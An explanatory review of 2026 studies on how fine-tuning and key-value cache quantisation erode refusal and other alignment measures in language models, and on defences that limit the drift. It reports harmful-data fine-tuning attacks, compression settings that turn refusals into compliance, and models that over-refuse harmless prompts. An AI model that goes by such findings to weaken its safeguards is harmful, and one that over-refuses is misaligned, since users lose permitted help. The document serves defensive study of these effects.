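In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen and Llama chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. They compared SFT with RLVR on 15 measures of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and acceptance of being shut down. They averaged the results over the two tasks for each of the 60 combinations of model and measure.

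| Change from the original model | SFT | RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clearly shifted | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Equivalent to the original, within 5 points | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Uncertain | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The shifts under SFT ranged from −26.0 to +18.4 points, and harmful and beneficial changes were roughly balanced. The three clear shifts under RLVR all occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused more jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes but made up more facts. Averaging over the two tasks may hide some changes, since a gain after mathematics training and a loss after programming would cancel out.

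RLVR includes a KL penalty, which may explain part of its advantage. Elcock and colleagues therefore added one to SFT:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model chooses between two tokens and gives one a probability of 0.9. If training lowers this to 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 before weighting by $\beta$. If training lowers it to 0.5, the penalty is 0.51, so the penalty restricts small changes much less than large ones.

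In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, the average drift over 112 more detailed measurements was 4.68 points without the penalty. It fell to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points as $\beta$ rose to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The penalty also reversed some beneficial changes, because it pulls the model towards the original whether or not the original was better. It may also slow learning of the new task, so a fair comparison would use models with the same task accuracy.

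The researchers then looked for matching changes inside the models. They measured the distance between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and divided the distance after training by the distance before. Changes in this ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in refusal behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.92). The link may be weaker than this suggests, because several data points came from the same training runs, and because SFT changes both activations and behaviour more than RLVR does, which would produce some correlation by itself.

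On some behavioural measures, such as sycophancy, the scores of SFT models moved away from their original values early in training and later moved part of the way back, while the models' activations kept moving further away. A model that passes a behavioural test after fine-tuning may therefore still have changed considerably inside.

### The last stretch of pretraining

RLVR doesn't always preserve refusal this well. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that how much refusal a model loses can depend on the last text it saw in pretraining. They took OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and split it into six branches, each trained on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One branch got ordinary web pages, and another got safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. Every branch then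 went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal.

After SFT, the web and safety branches scored within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. The researchers then used RLVR to teach both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In a separate experiment, they used DPO on ordinary preference data.

| Result | Web branch | Safety branch |
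| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the new task after RLVR | 59.4% | 58.7% |
| Refusal lost under RLVR | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Refusal lost under DPO | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

Both branches learned the task equally well, so unequal learning doesn't explain the difference in refusal. Copying refusal phrases doesn't seem to explain it either. A branch trained on prose about norms and model behaviour had more of these phrases in its training data than the safety branch did, but it gained no consistent protection.

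The order of the text mattered too. DPO removed an average of 20.9 points of refusal across three sets of harmful requests when safety text came after filtered web text, and 35.9 points when it came before.

However, the safety branch also refused more harmless prompts and scored about 0.9 points lower on tests of ability. Classifier scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' outputs were. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, more than an ability to refuse the right requests.

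The effect also shrank when the 500 million tokens came later in pretraining. Under DPO, the advantage was 9.1 points when they were added after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. Developers of large models would probably need far more safety text to get the same benefit.

The 16.9-point loss is much larger than the typical shift Elcock and colleagues found under RLVR, even though both studies used a KL penalty. The starting models probably explain part of the difference. The OLMo model had little pretraining, had learned to refuse in a single round of SFT, and could hardly do the new task at first. Elcock and colleagues started from finished chat models, which may have had more robust refusal and less to learn.

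### How far can the weights move?

Small random changes to a model's weights keep it inside the safety basin, while larger ones end its safety abruptly. *AsFT* (2025) writes the test that Peng and colleagues used to find the basin as

$$f(\alpha, \beta) = S\big(\theta + \alpha\,\hat{d}_1 + \beta\,\hat{d}_2\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\hat{d}_1$ and $\hat{d}_2$ are random unit directions, and $S$ is the attack success rate. Peng and colleagues found the same basin when they replaced their search for refusal phrases with the safety classifier Llama Guard 2, and when they used a second set of harmful requests. The basin is therefore unlikely to be a product of how they detected refusals.

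But fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in random directions, and *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much this could matter. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.003$ to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B leaves the model's average safety score at 0.9 or higher. Across about 7 billion weights, this noise has a total length of roughly $0.003 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 250$.

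The paper uses this tolerance to derive a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning. The usual bound of this kind holds for any change $\delta$ to the weights, in any direction:

$$\text{average safety after the change} \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the average score before the change, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and both averages are over noisy copies of the model. With $p = 0.9$, a change of length 0.003 guarantees a score of only 0.61, and one of length 0.006 guarantees 0.24. Changing every weight by a millionth would give a length of about 0.08. A model that tolerates random noise of length 250 could therefore become unsafe after a far smaller change in the wrong direction. A wider basin extends the guarantee to proportionally longer changes, but it would have to be much wider to cover ordinary fine-tuning.

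### Why harmless updates may not stay harmless

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a fine-tuning update can turn towards the directions safety depends on, even if it starts perpendicular to them. Mathematics training could therefore reach these directions even if it misses them at first, as a random update almost entirely would. If safety depends on 100 directions out of a billion, only about a ten-millionth of a random update's squared length lies along them.

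They measure safety by the probability that the model gives to a set of reference responses, and assume that the aligned model $\theta^*$ already gives each response exactly the right probability. Any change can then only make safety worse. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the output probabilities react to movement in each direction. The argument then needs three conditions, which Springer and colleagues together call the Alignment Instability Condition:

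- Nearly all the sensitivity lies in a small set of directions, the sensitive subspace.
- The gradient of the fine-tuning loss, $g$, starts almost perpendicular to this subspace.
- The fine-tuning loss curves in a way that turns the gradient towards the subspace. In symbols, $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\| \ge \gamma$, where $P$ projects onto the subspace and $\gamma$ is the strength of the effect.

After training for a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

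$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + O(t^3).$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, because $g$ is almost perpendicular to that subspace. The second term has a component there that grows with $t^2$. The loss of safety depends on the square of that component's size, so it grows with $t^4$.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$. Safety depends only on $y$, with a safety loss of $4y^2$, while fine-tuning minimises $-x - xy$. At the starting point (0, 0), the fine-tuning gradient points only along $x$, so the first step doesn't change $y$. As $x$ grows, increasing $y$ also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training starts to increase $y$ too. After a short time $t$, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx t^2/2$, which makes the safety loss about $t^4$. Training for twice as long makes this loss 16 times as large, which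 would look like a long period of stability followed by a sudden failure.

Springer and colleagues' proof applies only if the curvature turns the gradient towards the sensitive subspace, although they describe the loss of alignment as inevitable. The proof also assumes that the original model is already optimal, which rules out improvement, whereas Elcock and colleagues found that many alignment scores improved.

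The argument is also weaker against defences than the paper suggests. In the two-dimensional example, removing the $y$ part of every update would keep $y$ at zero. The main theorem also treats the sensitive subspace as fixed, so it shows why checking the first update isn't enough, but not why correcting every update would fail. That would happen only if the sensitive subspace rotated during training. Springer and colleagues expect it to, and say that a defence would need to keep tracking it.

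Their experiments test only part of the theory. Sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions in both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and measured how far the weight changes overlapped with those directions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the overlap was generally higher for datasets that made the models more harmful. The overlap was less informative for LoRA, which saves computation by training only small additions to the weights. They didn't measure $\gamma$, which would take too much computation, and didn't test whether the loss grows with $t^4$.

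The results also varied a lot between models. Fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale of 1 to 5, but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's score fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10, after LoRA training on the same problems.

### Protecting the refusal cone

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, studied the loss of refusal in activations instead of weights. They computed a refusal cone for the original model and tracked three changes during fine-tuning:

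- *Directional drift*: activations on harmful requests point less strongly along the original cone's directions.
- *Cone distortion*: the cone rotates, and the activations come to depend mostly on one of its directions.
- *Task–safety interference*: training for the new task moves activations along the refusal directions instead of around them.

If the columns of $B_0$ and $B_t$ are the $k$ directions of the cone before and after training, the rotation is

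$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is again the nuclear norm. Two planes that share one line and are at 60 degrees to each other would score $1 - (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25$.

Their remedy, RefusalGuard, freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations. It adds a penalty for the part of each edit that lies in the space spanned by the original cone:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\|P_{\text{ref}}\,(\tilde{h} - h)\big\|^2.$$

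Here $h$ is the activation before the edit, $\tilde{h}$ is the activation after it, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the projection onto the refusal space. If the first coordinate lies in that space, an edit of (3, 4) has an interference of $3/5 = 0.6$ and a penalty of $9\lambda$. An edit of (0, 5) is equally long but has no penalty, so the model can still use that direction to learn the task.

The table shows what happened in Llama-3.1-8B.

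| Measure | Before training | Without the penalty | With RefusalGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with the original cone | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Rotation of the cone | 0 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success | 7% | 41% | 12% |

The best evidence for the method is the comparison with the version that has no penalty, because both versions edit activations in the same way. Raising $\lambda$ further reduced attack success to 7%, the original level, while the score on ordinary tasks fell from 78.1% without the penalty to 74.9%. But the alignment values are surprisingly high, since a value of 0.91 would put 83% of an activation's squared length into a four-dimensional cone in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

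RefusalGuard also helped when the training data were harmless. After LoRA training on school mathematics, attacks on Llama succeeded 36.0% of the time on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With RefusalGuard, the success rate was 3.5%, and accuracy on the mathematics problems was 79.3% instead of 81.0%. Results were similar after training on medical questions and general instructions.

In a harder test, the researchers trained each model on ten harmful examples and compared RefusalGuard with LoRA, circuit breakers and RepBend, which separates the activations of safe and unsafe text. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench and DirectHarm4, two sets of harmful requests.

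| Method | AdvBench: attack success | AdvBench: rated most harmful | DirectHarm4: attack success | DirectHarm4: rated most harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 70.5% | 67.0% | 69.0% | 65.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 23.0% | 34.0% | 21.5% | 32.5% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 28.0% | 10.5% | 26.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 33.0% |

The refusal rates and harmfulness ratings are hard to reconcile. On AdvBench, RefusalGuard kept the refusal rate at 99%, yet 21% of all responses got the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. Attack success and refusal rates always add up to 100%, so "success" probably means any response that didn't count as a refusal. Some responses may refuse in words and then help anyway, or one of the scoring methods may be unreliable. RefusalGuard's harmfulness ratings were still far better than LoRA's, but worse than RepBend's on DirectHarm4.

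### Does drift predict what a model loses?

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found only a weak relation between how far a model's refusal direction had moved and how much the model had deteriorated. They studied models that other people had fine-tuned and published, and measured the cosine similarity between each model's refusal direction and that of the chat model it came from. Among versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, but the relation to deterioration was weak across all the models. One might expect a stronger relation if a shift in refusal geometry explained the damage.

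The measure of deterioration averaged scores for safety, misuse for cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability, so this isn't quite a finding about safety. DynaGuard, based on Qwen3-1.7B, kept almost the same refusal direction but did 10.1 points worse on this average. Its safety score rose slightly, and most of the decline came from over-refusal and lost general ability. Sushi-Coder, based on the same model, is a clearer counterexample because its safety score fell by 13.5 points even though its refusal direction also barely moved.

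Han and Takahashi's results conflict less with those of Elcock and colleagues than they seem to. Han and Takahashi measured the angle between directions, while Elcock and colleagues measured the distance between harmful and harmless activations. If the difference between the two groups shrinks from (4, 0) to (1, 0), its direction stays the same but the separation falls by three quarters. If it instead changes from (4, 0) to (0, 4), the direction turns by 90 degrees and the separation stays the same. A model might still refuse well in that second case if its later layers had adapted to the new direction. The public models were also trained with many recipes, which could hide a relationship that appears in controlled experiments.

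Fine-tuning didn't always make these models less safe. The Llama 3.2 1B versions lost 4.9 points of safety on average, or 3.1 points excluding the pretrained model, which had never had safety training. The Qwen3-1.7B versions gained 0.7 points of safety on average, but their over-refusal score worsened by 20.1 points.

Han and Takahashi also propose a repair. They extract a safety direction $v$ from the original chat model and use it to change weight matrices $W$ in the fine-tuned model:

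$$W \leftarrow W + \lambda\,v\,(v^\top W).$$

The patch increases a layer's output along $v$ by a fraction $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an output of 5 along $v$ becomes 6, but an output of 0 stays at 0. It can therefore strengthen a weak safety signal in a layer, but it can't replace one that the layer no longer produces. The patch needs no training, and one patch works for every model derived from the same original.

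On the Llama versions, the patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original chat model's 55.8, but lowered the over-refusal score, where higher is better, from 30.0 to 27.9. The average of all four scores rose from 36.1 to 38.4, still below the original's 40.2. On versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the patch improved safety by 5.6 points but worsened over-refusal by 7.6. The movement of the refusal direction didn't reliably predict which models would benefit.

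The size of these gains is uncertain. Three language models judged the responses, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. For the smaller models, using one judge's verdicts instead of the majority's could turn the measured safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi did not test adaptive attacks.

### Storing numbers at lower precision

*Quantisation* stores each number with fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, quantised the key-value cache, which holds the vectors that a model's attention layers need from earlier tokens. They left the weights at 16 bits and measured the share of original refusals that turned into compliance in 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

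No precision was safe for all the models. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, while Qwen 2.5 7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits. Developers often check a compressed model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, but this can miss a loss of refusals. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals although its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original value. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals although its perplexity had risen to 31.

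Mistral provides the clearest evidence that compression can damage refusal separately from general ability. Qwen's perplexity rose about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, so nonsense, rather than usable harmful answers, may have replaced many of its refusals.

The explanation is that simple quantisation uses one scale for all of a layer's *channels*, the individual coordinates of the stored vectors, and a few channels have extreme values. With $b$ bits, it divides the widest range into $2^b - 1$ steps. If an extreme channel has a range of 150 and a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 3, the 15 steps at 4 bits each have size 10, so rounding removes nearly all the variation in the refusal channel. With a separate scale for each channel, the refusal channel gets steps of 0.2 and keeps most of its information.

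Separate scales help much less when the refusal channels are themselves the extreme ones. The researchers derive the proportion of rounding error that separate scales remove from those channels:

$$1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2},$$

where $\overline{R_S^2}$ is the average squared range of the refusal channels and $R$ is the widest range in the layer. In the example above, separate scales remove 99.96% of the error. If the refusal channels have 90% of the widest range, they remove only 19%.

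The researchers infer where the refusal channels are by using 20 prompts to measure how many lost refusals return when the most sensitive layer is given separate scales. More than 70% returned in five of the nine main models, including Gemma and Mistral, and between 30% and 70% in the other four, including Llama and Qwen. No model fell below 30%, the range that the researchers associate with refusal channels that coincide with the extreme ones. The test is therefore good evidence that extreme values can drown out refusal in ordinary channels, but only indirect evidence that refusal sometimes occupies the extreme channels.

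The remedy also depends on how many layers are sensitive. In Qwen 2.5 7B, quantising only the first layer to 3 bits removed 68.8% of refusals, so keeping that layer at 16 bits is an obvious fix. In Yi-1.5-9B, quantising had a wider effect, with 33 of the 48 layers each accounting for a loss of more than 10%, so protecting a single layer isn't enough. Choosing the remedy to suit the model restored up to 97% of the lost refusals.

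Less extreme compression can also weaken refusal. With vLLM, a common program for running language models, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals in one 8-bit format and 7.1% in a more precise one. Compression can also increase over-refusal. At 2 bits, Yi lost 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe prompts while its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, so it had largely lost the ability to tell them apart.

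*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, an abstract by the same researchers for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, suggests that these differences could reconcile the single-direction and multi-direction accounts of refusal. Refusal would be concentrated in some models and distributed in others, depending on their post-training. But the 11 models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and refusal can be spread over many layers while using only one direction in each. A better test would be to quantise models that share pretraining and differ only in post-training, such as the SFT and ORPO versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen that Nguyen and colleagues compared.
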